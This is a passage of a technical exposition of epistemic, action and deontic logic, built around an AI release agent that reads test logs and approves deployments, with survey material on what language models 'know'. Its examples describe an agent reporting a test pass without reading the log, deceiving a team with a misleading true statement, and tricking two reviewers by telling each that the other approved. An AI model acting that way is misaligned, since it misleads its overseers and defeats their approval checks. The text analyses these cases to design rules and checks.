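Axiom 4 fails if the agent might have lost the record of opening the log. This possibility adds an arrow from s1 to s3, so at s1 the agent considers both s1 and s3 possible. The tests passed in both, so K_a p is true at s1. But K_a p is false at s3, because an arrow leads from there to s4. At s1 the agent therefore knows p without knowing that it does. Axiom 5 fails as well. At s1 the agent has read the log, so it does not know that the log is unread. But it cannot rule out s3, where it does know this, so at s1 it does not know that it lacks this knowledge.

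No interpreted system contains this agent. If the record is gone, the local state is *unread*, and the agent does not know p. If the record is still there, the agent can tell s1 from s3. A modeller who wants introspection to fail therefore has to define knowledge by something other than local states. Engineers lose little by keeping introspection, because K_a K_a p doesn't require self-reflection, and even a program with a single variable satisfies it.

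### Knowing everything that follows

A more damaging property of K_a is that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows. If φ → ψ is true in every state of a model, then an agent that knows φ in that model also knows ψ.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ → ψ | true in every state |
| 2 | K_a(φ → ψ) | what is true in every state is true in every state the agent considers possible |
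| 3 | K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | principle K |
| 4 | K_a φ → K_a ψ | from 2 and 3 |

Logicians call this logical omniscience. This assumption saves work in verification. Once an engineer has checked that an acknowledgement implies receipt of the bit, she need not search the model again to conclude that a sender that knows of the acknowledgement also knows of the receipt. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues make the assumption explicitly when they reason about two people exchanging e-mails, each of whom can deduce whatever the other can.

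It is dangerous for the release agent. Suppose the agent has read the source code of the program and its tests, and the tests always give the same result on the same code. If the tests will pass, they will pass in every global state where the agent has this code in its local state, so K_a p is true before anyone has run them. The rule would let the agent report a pass without opening the log. No agent can work out the result of a large test suite just by holding the code in memory, and the team did not mean to permit this.

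Language models fail at much shorter inferences. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals, whether platypuses lay eggs and whether mammals lay eggs. It answered yes, yes and no. An agent that satisfies KD45 cannot believe all three answers, because together they are contradictory. The last question can be read as being about mammals in general, and many people would also answer no, but people aren't logically omniscient either.

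Logicians have offered several weaker notions.

**Awareness.** Fagin and Halpern give each state a set of formulas that the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows φ if K_a φ is true *and* φ is in the set. In the source-code example, p would stay out of the set until the agent had obtained the result. The logic does not specify what belongs in the set, so a modeller may include p ∧ r and leave out r ∧ p. The modeller must still do the hard part by hand, which is deciding what the agent has actually worked out.

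**Algorithmic knowledge.** Halpern, Moses and Vardi put an algorithm into the agent's local state. The algorithm takes a formula and the agent's data, and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent knows φ if the algorithm returns "yes" for φ. This is close to how programs work, but principle T no longer holds automatically, because the algorithm may return "yes" for a false formula. Someone has to prove that it never does, which is feasible for twenty lines of code that search a log for the word "failed", but nobody can prove it for a language model.

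**Explicit belief.** Hector Levesque evaluates belief in *situations*, which are like states except that a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. An agent that believes p need not believe q ∨ ¬q, because q may be neither true nor false in some situation it considers. It can also believe p and p → q without believing q. But the modeller has to make sense of situations in which the tests both passed and failed, and the agent still automatically believes some consequences of its beliefs, such as p when it believes p ∧ q.

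Awareness and algorithmic knowledge suit the release rule better than explicit belief, because the concern is whether the agent has done the work. A sensible version of the rule would require both that K_a p is true and that the agent's own procedure for reading the log has returned "yes". The first condition guarantees that the report is true, and the second that the agent has read the log.

### What "knows" can mean for a language model

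A language model computes its next words from its context (the text so far) and its weights (the numbers fixed by training). Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system knows anything. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that present language models do not know things and 11% said that they do, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. A majority of each group agreed with a definition on which knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth, but it is an open question how to test a language model for that.

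Engineers need something they can test, and they use the word in three ways:

- **Context.** The model knows φ if its context contains the information that φ.
- **Answers.** The model knows φ if it reliably gives the right answer when asked.
- **Activations.** The model knows φ if the numbers it computes on the way to an answer encode that φ is true.

The context reading is the closest to an interpreted system, with the context as the local state. In principle the local state also includes the weights, but nobody can list the states of the world that are compatible with billions of numbers. Recent experiments show that the three readings often disagree, so it matters which one a rule uses.

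A model can have the right information in its context and still give the wrong answer. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on questions about long documents, once with only the pages that hold the answer and once with pages retrieved by a search. Even when the retrieved pages included all the right ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 percentage points lower than with the right pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, which is much newer than Gemini 2.5, lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points.

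Stronger models have narrowed this gap, at least for simple look-ups. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash found a single relevant passage and answered correctly every time, in texts of up to a million characters. When the answer required combining two passages, its accuracy at a million characters fell to 93%, GPT-5's to 81% and GPT-4.1's to 62%. *MemTrace* (2026) examines long-term memory with 300 questions chosen to be hard. A simple search program failed to reach the evidence for only 21 of them, but another 220 went unsolved even though the program could reach the evidence.

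An agent can also read a value correctly and later record it wrongly. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a set of long tasks for agents, includes a run in which the model reads a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later records the same reading as 2.46. A release agent that made this mistake with a count of failed tests would send the wrong number even though the right one was in its context.

A model can answer one question about a fact correctly and another incorrectly, so the answers reading depends on which questions count. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without access to any documents. In the paper, a model *encodes* a fact if it can supply it in at least one of two tasks that begin with the original passage. It *knows* the fact only if it correctly answers all four questions about it, two in the direction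 of the original text and two in reverse. A model passes a task or question if more than half of its gradable answers from eight attempts are right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without intermediate reasoning and 11–12% with it. Rewording a question made no significant difference, but reversing it did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded in the original direction and 74% in reverse. The reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers that they could not produce.

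Standard epistemic logic cannot represent an agent that knows a fact when asked one question about it but not when asked another. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" are about the same fact. The logic represents that fact as a single set of states, so K_a is either true of it or not. Calderon and colleagues' stricter standard is a reasonable substitute, though a model that meets it on four questions may fail on a fifth.

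**Knowledge in the activations but not in the answer.** In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with what a *probe* can find inside them. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, and theirs was trained to predict whether a proposed answer was correct. For each of about 1,700 questions, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher score.

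One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. The candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. When the researchers scored the answers by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to generate them, the right answer scored higher in three pairs. When they instead asked the model whether each answer was true, the right answer scored higher in five. The probe ordered all eight pairs correctly, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 answers.

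Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

The comparison slightly favours the probe, which was trained on examples with the right answers marked, while the scores from the outputs used no such examples. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of that training, so the probe cannot have memorised them, but it may have learned how to judge answers of this type. The experiment also covers only small models.

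*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for caution. The researchers trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models to separate true statements from false ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored at least 0.96 on simple statements, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores fell as the researchers added typos, scrambled the word order or translated the statements. They had trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline came from the activations and not from probes that had seen only clean text. It remained when they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in the original wording. A correct answer therefore does not guarantee that the activations will still mark the statement as true when the wording changes.

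In s3 the agent has not read the log, so its context says nothing about the test result, and the context reading correctly implies that it does not know p. On the answers reading, it may seem to know p. If most test runs pass, the agent may answer "yes, they passed" to every version of the question, and in s3 it will be right each time. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out facts that a model could guess, but a test result is easy to guess. A probe would not help either, because the agent has the same context in s3 and s4, and therefore the same activations. A probe that labels "the tests passed" as true in both states is right in s3 only by luck.

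An engineer can fix both by changing the fact as well as the wording, then asking the same questions in s4. An agent that still answers "yes" in s4 did not know the proposition in s3. The context reading needs a different check, because an agent can have the log in its context and report a pass without using the log. The engineer can replace the log with one that records a failure and see whether the agent's report changes.

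## Does: performing an action and bringing about a result

Suppose the release agent knows that the tests passed and approves the release, and the program then goes live. The record shows that the agent approved the release, but not that it put the program live, because a reviewer may have had to approve too. "What did the agent do?" can mean either "Which action did it perform?" or "What did it bring about?", and the answers can differ. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) make a similar distinction for self-driving cars in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*. "The car will change lanes" may be true only because the car is about to slide on a slippery patch, whereas "the car sees to it that it changes lanes" means that the car plays an active part.

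Logicians have mostly studied the two questions separately. In *Action theories*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) divide logics of action into those that identify an action with its result and those that also represent the means.

### Which action the agent performed

The formula do(a, α) means only that agent a performs action α. An engineer can usually tell from a log whether it is true, but she has to decide what α names. If the server rejects the agent's call to the deployment tool, do(a, *deploy*) is true if *deploy* names the call but false if it names a successful deployment.

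do(a, α) also leaves out the time. The event calculus, a way of reasoning about events and their effects in first-order logic, puts it in. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, write happens(action(a, α), t) for "a performs an action of type α at time t". The inner part, action(a, α), combines an agent with a type of action and names an event, so it is neither true nor false. Only "happens" turns it into a formula. With times, one can state that the release agent opened the log before it reported:

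happens(action(a, report), t) → ∃s (s < t ∧ happens(action(a, open), s))

The event calculus also has formulas for effects. An event *initiates* some facts and *terminates* others, and a fact that an event has initiated holds until another event terminates it. Deploying build 412 initiates "412 is live" and terminates "409 is live".

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord needed to represent both an action and its effects to apply the doctrine of double effect, which permits some actions with a harmful side effect but does not permit harm as a means to a good end. In their two test cases, somebody can save two people from a runaway trolley, either by switching it onto a track where a third person stands or by pushing that person in front of it. The third person dies in both cases, but their program permits the switch and rejects the push, because only the push uses harm to the third person to stop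 the trolley.

Dynamic logic describes what an action *would* lead to. Its formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every execution of α. It is a box whose accessible states are those in which an execution of α can end, and the diamond ⟨α⟩φ means that at least one execution ends with φ true. Computer scientists developed this logic in the 1970s to prove programs correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) explains, P → [S]Q expresses that if P holds before program S runs, Q holds when S ends. The action in the brackets can be a whole procedure, made from simpler actions by sequence, choice, repetition and tests. Herzig and colleagues use the example of chopping until a tree is down. The same pattern gives "deploy until the program is live":

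(¬live?; deploy)\*; live?

Here the question mark tests whether a formula is true, the semicolon means "and then", and the star means "any number of times".

The formula [deploy]live may be true even if nobody ever deploys anything. It is also true if deploying is impossible, because then there is no execution that could leave the program not live. An engineer who wants to know that the deployment works must also check ⟨deploy⟩live. Some versions of dynamic logic add an operator for the action that actually takes place, with the principle that any action an agent performs was possible.

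Someone also has to write down what an action leaves unchanged, and a complete list is very long. This is the frame problem. The AI researcher Raymond Reiter proposed a partial solution that uses one axiom for each fact that can change. If only deployments and rollbacks affect whether the program is live, the axiom is that after any possible action A,

[A]live ↔ (A = deploy ∨ (live ∧ A ≠ rollback)).

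The program is live after action A if A was a deployment, or if the program was already live and A was not a rollback. This axiom covers opening the log, sending a report and every other action without listing them, but it assumes that the modeller knows all the actions that matter.

### What the agent brought about

The operator E_a φ, "a brings it about that φ", keeps the result and drops the action. In its weakest form it obeys only two principles:

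- E_a φ → φ (what an agent brings about is true);
- if φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then so are E_a φ and E_a ψ.

Most versions add that if an agent brings about φ and brings about ψ, it also brings about φ ∧ ψ, and that no agent brings about a tautology such as "the tests passed or they didn't".

However, an agent that brings about φ ∧ ψ need not bring about φ. Suppose the inference from E_a(φ ∧ ψ) to E_a φ were valid, and let a bring it about that the program goes live. "The program goes live" is equivalent to "the program goes live, and the tests passed or they didn't", so a brings this about too. By the inference, a also brings it about that the tests passed or they didn't, but this is a tautology, and no agent brings about a tautology. E_a is therefore not a box like K_a, for which the inference always holds.

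Herzig and colleagues present a semantics due to Dag Elgesem, in which the modeller lists, for each state and each goal, the states where the agent exercises its ability to reach that goal. E_a φ is true at a state if that state is on its own list for φ. An agent has the ability if the list isn't empty, so a lion in a zoo can catch a zebra even if it never does. But the logic hardly restricts these lists. If the release agent and a reviewer both approve a release, the modeller can make E_a live either true or false in that state.

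### Choices and histories

Stit theory ("stit" is short for "sees to it that") defines what an agent brings about in terms of the choices each agent has. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced it in 1988. The theory represents time as a tree of moments, where each moment has one past but may have several possible futures. A *history* is a complete path through the tree.

At each moment, an agent's options divide the histories through that moment into groups, called choice cells. By choosing, the agent keeps the histories in one cell and rules out the rest, but it usually can't select a single history. Two histories that separate only later are in the same cell now, because the agent can't yet choose between them.

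The theory also assumes that agents are independent. Whichever cell each agent picks, at least one history lies in all the chosen cells. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (Khaitovich, 2022) takes this to mean that no agent can deprive another of a choice at the same moment.

Formulas are true or false at a moment *on a history*, since what will happen depends on the history. Two operators are needed:

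- □φ, "φ is settled", is true if φ is true on every history through the present moment.
- [a]φ, "a sees to it that φ", is true on a history h if φ is true on every history in the cell of a that contains h.

*Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) paraphrases the second as "agent i guarantees that ϕ holds regardless of what the others do". The brackets now contain an agent, not an action as in dynamic logic.

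[a]φ has an odd consequence. If φ is settled, it is true on every history and therefore on every history in the agent's cell, so □φ implies [a]φ. Once the tests have passed, the release agent "sees to it" that they passed, whatever it does next. In *The deliberative stit* (1995), John Horty and Belnap studied an operator without this consequence, which requires in addition that φ could have failed:

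dstit_a φ = [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ

Under Belnap and Perloff's original operator, agent a has brought about φ if an earlier choice by a guaranteed that φ would be true now, and φ could have been false now had a chosen otherwise. This is close to what people usually mean when they ask who caused an incident, but the model must include the earlier choice.

### Approval by two agents

Suppose deployment needs approval from both the release agent a and a reviewer b. Each approves or refuses without waiting for the other, and the program goes live only if both approve. There are four histories:

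| History | a | b | live | do(a, approve) | [a]live | [a]¬live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | approves | approves | true | true | false | false |
| h2 | approves | refuses | false | true | false | false |
| h3 | refuses | approves | false | false | false | true |
| h4 | refuses | refuses | false | false | false | true |

The release agent's cells are {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, and the reviewer's are {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. In h1 the program goes live after a approves, but a does not see to it that the program goes live, because h2 is in the same cell and the program doesn't go live there. The same holds for the reviewer. Only the two together see to it, since h1 is the only history in both of their chosen cells. But when a refuses in h3, a does see to it that the program does not go live, because it doesn't go live in either h3 or h4. The program could have gone live, as it does in h1,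 so dstit_a ¬live is true as well.

By approving, a does guarantee that the program goes live *if the reviewer approves*. This conditional is true in h1 and h2 and false in h3.

In h4 both agents see to it that the program doesn't go live, although either refusal alone would have been enough. The deliberative operator requires only that φ fails on some history, and other agents may also have chosen differently on that history. It therefore doesn't test whether the result depended on the agent's choice.

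Stit theory defines ability as ◇[a]φ, where ◇ means "on some history through this moment". The release agent has the ability to keep the program from going live but not to put it live. An agent can have an ability without knowing how to use it. As Duijf and colleagues point out, anyone who may pick a card from a face-down deck has the ability, in this sense, to pick the queen of diamonds.

Most people would still say that a shares responsibility when both approve. Two obvious weaker definitions don't capture this. Under the first, a is responsible for φ if φ is true and would have been false whatever else a had chosen. This works in h1, but not if a also has an emergency command that puts the program live without the reviewer. The program would still have gone live if a had used that command instead of approving, so a would not count as responsible in h1. The second definition requires only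 that φ *might* have been false if a had chosen otherwise. The reviewer approves in h1 but refuses in h4, where a chooses otherwise, so this definition makes a responsible for the reviewer's approval, which a had no influence on.

### Omissions

The simplest way to describe an omission is ¬do(a, open), which means that the agent does not open the log. This is true of an agent that had the chance to open the log and didn't, and also of an agent that nobody had switched on. Omissions are also hard to express in dynamic logic, because [α]φ needs the name of an action. One can add an operation that turns "open" into "not open", but logicians disagree about what action that is. It could be any action other than opening the log, or it could be doing nothing at all.

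Stit theory expresses refraining as dstit_a ¬dstit_a φ, which means that a sees to it that it does not see to it that φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* also describes an older account by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in which an agent refrains from bringing something about if it is able to but doesn't. The two accounts agree when the operator is the deliberative one. Whether a sees to it that φ depends only on a's choice, so if dstit_a φ is false on one history, it is false on every history in the same cell. The agent's choice therefore guarantees ¬dstit_a φ, and the only remaining condition for refraining is that the agent could have seen to it that φ.

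In h1, the release agent could have blocked the release by refusing, so by approving the release it refrained from blocking it. The program also went live in h1. Together, these two facts mean that the agent *let* the program go live, which neither of the weaker definitions captured. In h3 the agent refused, but it did not refrain from putting the program live, because it never had the power to put it live alone.

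The formula applies to itself as well. An agent that refrains from refraining from blocking the release blocks it.

### Failed attempts

Suppose the release agent calls the deployment tool but the server is down. If *deploy* names the call, do(a, deploy) is true. But E_a live and [a]live are both false, because *live* is false and an agent can bring about only what is true. The agent may still have seen to it that its request left the machine.

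Stit theory is less convincing about attempts that succeed. If the server sometimes rejects valid requests, the agent's cell contains a history in which the server rejects this one, so [a]live is false even when the request goes through. On this account, agents hardly ever bring about results that depend on luck or unreliable equipment. An engineer can leave server failures out of the model, as she could leave out stale logs when modelling knowledge, but she should record the omission. Requiring only that the agent usually succeeds would be more natural, as a good darts player usually hits the bullseye. The philosopher Anthony Kenny understood ability this way, but Herzig and colleagues write that nobody has formalised his sense of it satisfactorily.

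Attempts also help with an objection to the independence of agents. In an example from Herzig and colleagues, two people want to go through a narrow door. Each can go through if the other stands still, but they can't both go through at once, so the two actions are not independent, although the attempts are. Similarly, if only one program at a time can hold the lock for deployments, the modeller should treat *trying* to take the lock as the choice and let the rest of the model determine which attempt succeeds.

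### Acting through another agent

Suppose the release agent, a, gets another program, b, to delete a file. In the weak logic, E_a E_b φ means that a brings it about that b brings about φ. According to an old legal maxim, whoever acts through another acts himself, which would give E_a E_b φ → E_a φ. Some logicians accept this principle and others, including Elgesem, reject it. Nicolas Troquard's version concludes only that a and b bring about φ *together*. Felipe Santos and colleagues use two operators, one for indirect agency, which obeys the maxim, and one for direct agency, under which a does not bring about φ if a gets b to do it. The logic of E_a is weak enough that any of these principles can be added to it.

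In stit theory, [a][b]φ implies that φ was settled all along. The proof uses independence:

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [a][b]φ is true on history h | assumption |
| 2 | some history k lies both in a's cell for h and in b's cell for h′, where h′ is any history through this moment | independence |
| 3 | [b]φ is true on k | k is in a's cell for h |
| 4 | φ is true on h′ | h′ is in b's cell for k |

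Since h′ could be any history, φ is true on all of them. The result is stronger with the deliberative operator, where dstit_a dstit_b φ can never be true. It would make φ settled, but dstit_b φ requires that φ could have failed.

One can avoid this by using two moments, so that a gives the instruction at the first and b carries it out at the second. But if b always obeys, a's instruction already guarantees the deletion, so b has no choice left and does not see to the deletion under the deliberative operator. If b might refuse but obeys, b sees to the deletion and a does not. A rule that forbids a to see to the deletion would then not cover a deletion that a ordered. The team needs another rule that forbids the order itself, and do(a, α) is enough to express it.

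### Prohibiting a tool call and prohibiting an outcome

A prohibition on a tool call should use do(a, α). The release agent breaks F do(a, delete) whenever it calls the delete tool, regardless of whether the call succeeds or who else was involved. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord achieve the same effect by putting ¬happens(action(a, α), t) inside an obligation that also states the time and the situation. Such a rule covers only the actions it names, so an agent forbidden to call "delete" can still destroy a file by overwriting it.

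A prohibition on an outcome should use the deliberative operator. If *lost* means that the customers' data are gone, F dstit_a lost covers deletion, overwriting and any other method that is certain to destroy the data. The plain operator would be a mistake because, if the data were gone before the agent started, *lost* would be settled and [a]lost would be true whatever the agent did. The agent would then break F [a]lost even by doing nothing.

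Neither version restrains the release agent when deployment needs two approvals, because no history in the table makes [a]live true. A team that wants its agent to keep a bad release from going live needs one of two stronger rules:

- **O [a]¬live**: the agent must see to it that the program doesn't go live. It breaks this rule by approving, even if the reviewer then refuses.
- **F (live ∧ dstit_a ¬dstit_a ¬live)**: the program must not go live after the agent has refrained from blocking it. The agent breaks this rule only if both approve.

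The first rule is better if the agent's approval should mean something by itself, because under the second, an agent that approves everything complies as long as the reviewer is careful. The first rule also needs the plain operator. If the reviewer has already refused, it is settled that the program won't go live, so the agent meets O [a]¬live automatically. With the deliberative operator, the agent could not meet the obligation in that case.

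Rules about outcomes are harder to check than rules about tool calls. A log records one history, which is enough to tell whether the agent called a tool. An engineer checking whether the agent brought about a result also has to know which choices the agent and others had, and what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

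## Says: asserting, lying and speaking for another

A log that shows which tools the release agent called also shows which messages it sent, so an engineer can usually tell whether say(a, p) is true. Someone first has to decide that a message such as "all green" has the content p. Even then, the formula leaves open whether the tests passed and whether the agent believes that they did. Two other inferences can fail as well:

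- **From say(a, φ) to say(a, ψ), where φ implies ψ.** "All 300 tests passed" implies "test 17 passed", but an agent that sent the first message need not have sent the second.
- **From ¬say(a, φ) to say(a, ¬φ).** An agent that has not reported a pass has not thereby reported a failure.

Because "say" does not carry over to consequences, it is not a box like K_a.

### Sincere reports, lies, bluffs and errors

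Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, classifies announcements by what the speaker believes. An agent that says φ is

- **sincere** if it believes φ: B_a φ;
- **lying** if it believes that φ is false: B_a ¬φ;
- **bluffing** if it believes neither: ¬B_a φ ∧ ¬B_a ¬φ.

If agent a's beliefs are consistent, every message falls under exactly one of these. The classification doesn't depend on whether φ is true, but a sincere message with false content is called an **honest error** (B_a φ ∧ ¬φ).

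Suppose the release agent reports a pass in each of its four states. The kind of message this is depends on what the agent believes before it reads the log. A cautious agent believes only what it knows, while the assuming agent from earlier believes the tests passed until it reads otherwise.

| State | Cautious agent | Assuming agent |
|---|---|---|
| s1: passed, read | sincere and true | sincere and true |
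| s2: failed, read | lie | lie |
| s3: passed, unread | bluff that happens to be true | sincere, and true by luck |
| s4: failed, unread | bluff that happens to be false | honest error |

A lie can also be true. If this week's tests passed but an agent believes they failed because it read an old log, the agent is lying when it reports a pass, even though its report is correct.

Most philosophers also require an intention to deceive. In their view, a liar makes a statement to somebody, believes it is false and intends to deceive that person, but need not succeed. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compares formal definitions of lying with these conditions. In 2010, Chiaki Sakama and colleagues published the earliest of the reviewed definitions that meets them all. It requires that the speaker believes φ is false and intends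 the hearer to believe φ. Without the requirement about intention, an agent that knew today's tests had failed would be lying if it wrote "the tests passed" in a sample report for a manual. Van Ditmarsch leaves intention out. An engineer can often do the same by counting only the messages on the channel the team uses for real reports, which is easier than finding out what a program intends.

Unlike lying, deception has to succeed, but it doesn't require a false statement. The release agent might tell the team, truthfully, that the test run finished without a crash, intending them to conclude, falsely, that the tests passed. If they do, the agent has deceived them without lying, and a check only for lies would miss this.

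A bluff can also become a lie when the message is about the speaker's own mind. At s3, the cautious agent bluffs if it says "the tests passed". But it knows that it has not read the log, so it believes that it does not know the result. If it says "I *know* that the tests passed", it is therefore lying by the definition, although both messages mislead the team about the same thing. Van Ditmarsch would rather call both messages bluffs. He proposes that, before classifying a message, we rewrite its formula so that it does not begin with the speaker's own beliefs.

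### What a message does to its hearer

Van Ditmarsch treats an announcement as an action that changes the model. The speaker's arrows stay the same, while the hearer keeps only the arrows that lead to states where the speaker believes what it says. The change is the same for a sincere message, a lie and a bluff, because a trusting hearer takes all three to be sincere.

Suppose Bob cannot tell any of the four states apart, and the cautious agent lies to him at s2. The only state where this agent believes p is s1, so after the lie all Bob's arrows lead to s1. He believes that the tests passed, that the agent has read the log and that it was sincere. The agent still believes that the tests failed, and it believes that Bob now thinks they passed.

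The assuming agent believes p at s1, s3 and s4, so under the same rule Bob keeps the arrows to all three. The tests failed at s4, so Bob does not come to believe that they passed. He learns only that the agent has not read of a failure. A team that knows its agent assumes a pass can therefore trust the agent's sincerity completely and still learn little from its reports.

Bob may have already read the log himself and believe that the tests failed. If the cautious agent then tells him they passed, he has no arrow left, so by the definition of a box he believes every proposition. Van Ditmarsch models three kinds of hearer. The first accepts the message anyway and ends up with inconsistent beliefs. The second ignores any message that contradicts what he believes. The third accepts it and gives up enough of his old beliefs to stay consistent, which requires a model that also ranks states by how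 plausible he finds them. A program that receives reports from the release agent needs one of the last two policies, and only the third lets it accept a late correction that contradicts what it already believes.

A hearer can be certain whether a false report is a lie or an error only if he knows enough about what the speaker has seen. If an agent reports that the tests passed and Bob believes that they failed, he takes the report for an error if he believes that the agent thinks they passed, and for a lie if he believes that the agent thinks they failed. He may be wrong either way because his beliefs about the agent's beliefs can be false.

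### Lies that become true

A puzzle about consecutive numbers shows how a lie can later become true. Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3. Each knows only their own number and that the two numbers, which may include 0, differ by one. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number. Bill then says that he knows hers, but he is lying. If Bill had 1, he could have worked out from Anne's remark that she did not have 0 and so had 2. Anne therefore concludes that he has 1 and, in an honest error, says that she knows his number. Only someone with 2 could have made that error, so Bill now does know Anne's number.

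Bill's lie became true through Anne's answer, but some false sentences become true just by being announced. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies these sentences. For simplicity, it leaves the speaker out of the model, so a "lie" is just a false announcement, and the hearer keeps only the arrows to states where the announced sentence is true.

Their main example is p ∨ B_b p. Suppose the tests failed and Bob has no opinion about them. The release agent tells him, "Either the tests passed or you believe that they did," which is false. Bob knows that he doesn't believe the tests passed, so he rules out the second half in every state he considers possible and keeps only the states where the tests passed. He now believes that they passed, which makes the sentence true. The same happens in every state where the sentence is false and Bob considers a pass possible. By contrast,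 "the tests passed and you believe that they did" becomes true only if the tests did pass and Bob was unsure.

A lie can also change the facts so that it becomes true. Ågotnes and colleagues describe two friends who are each told falsely that the other is going to a party, so both go. An agent that needs two reviewers could exploit this by telling each that the other has approved. If both then approve, both messages become true. Someone checking messages for truth should therefore compare each one with the facts at the time the agent sent it.

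### Moore's sentence

At s3 the following sentence is true of the release agent:

> The tests passed, but I do not know that they did.

In symbols this is p ∧ ¬K_a p. Philosophers call such sentences Moorean after G. E. Moore, who noticed how absurd it is to assert "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence is consistent, since s3 makes it true, but the agent can never know it:

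| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K_a(p ∧ ¬K_a p) | assumption |
| 2 | K_a p | from 1, since p follows from the conjunction |
| 3 | K_a ¬K_a p | from 1, in the same way |
| 4 | ¬K_a p | from 3, since what an agent knows is true |

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so the assumption is false in every state. The proof doesn't use introspection, so even an agent that doesn't know what it knows cannot know this sentence.

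Other people can know it. Bob may have seen the results and know that the agent has not opened the log. If he tells the agent "the tests passed and you don't know it", the sentence is true when he says it but becomes false once the agent receives the message. Before the message, the agent could not tell s3 from s4. The sentence is true only at s3, so the agent now knows that the tests passed.

Moore's own version uses "believe" instead of "know", so line 4 is not available, because beliefs can be false. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, works out which principles are needed instead. If an agent's beliefs are consistent (principle D) and it believes that it believes whatever it believes (principle 4), it cannot believe "p, but I don't believe p". Without principle 4 it can, but only when the sentence is false. Yamada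 also proves that in S5, the system for knowledge, the formulas that an agent cannot know are exactly those that become false if somebody truthfully announces them often enough, as Bob's sentence did after one announcement.

### Say only what you know

The release agent's rule is a special case of a norm for assertion in general. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 1996 that one should assert φ only if one knows φ. Two weaker norms are that one should say only what one believes, and that one should say only what is true. A report of a pass separates them as follows:

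- **Belief from truth.** At s4, the assuming agent follows the belief norm and breaks the truth norm. At s3, the cautious agent does the reverse, because it has no belief about the result but happens to be right.
- **Knowledge from truth.** The cautious agent's bluff at s3 satisfies the truth norm but not the knowledge norm, because the agent only guessed.
- **Knowledge from belief.** The assuming agent satisfies the belief norm at s4, where the tests failed, but does not know that they passed.

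One could combine the two weaker norms and require the agent to say only things that it believes and that are true. The assuming agent at s3 meets this requirement without having looked at the log. In Williamson's lottery example, it would be wrong to tell someone flatly that her ticket has lost just because the odds were poor, even if it has lost. It would be wrong for the same reason for an agent to report a pass just because 98% of test runs pass.

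Moore's sentence provides another argument for the knowledge norm. "The tests passed, but I do not know that they did" is an absurd report, and the knowledge norm forbids it in every state because no agent can know it of itself. The truth norm permits it at s3, where it is true. The belief norm permits the assuming agent to report it at both s3 and s4, because the agent's beliefs lead from both states to s3, so it believes the sentence in both.

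The hearer benefits too. If Bob can rely on the agent to say only what it knows, he can keep just the arrows to states where the agent *knows* that the tests passed. That leaves only s1, even with the assuming agent, so Bob comes to believe that the tests passed.

The usual objection to the knowledge norm is that it is too strict. An agent that has carefully read a stale log, with no sign that it was stale, seems blameless when it reports a pass, yet it didn't know that the tests had passed. Defenders reply that the agent broke the norm but has a good excuse, like a person who breaks a promise through no fault of her own. This reply is reasonable for people, but an engineer still has to decide whether the monitor should raise an alarm. As in the stale-log example, if a model includes one rare fault, the agent may know nothing about the tests, and the norm would then bar it from reporting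 anything about them. It is often better to change the message. An agent that has read the log does know that *the log it read records a pass*, and it can report that instead.

### The says operator

Computer security uses a different notion of saying. A system that receives the request "delete file 1" has to decide whether to carry it out. *Calculus for Access Control*, by Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, separates this decision into two tasks. Authentication establishes who made a statement, for example whether the request came from the user or an intruder. Authorisation establishes whether to trust that source on that statement. A "principal" is anything that can be such a source. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, principals include people, machines and communication channels.

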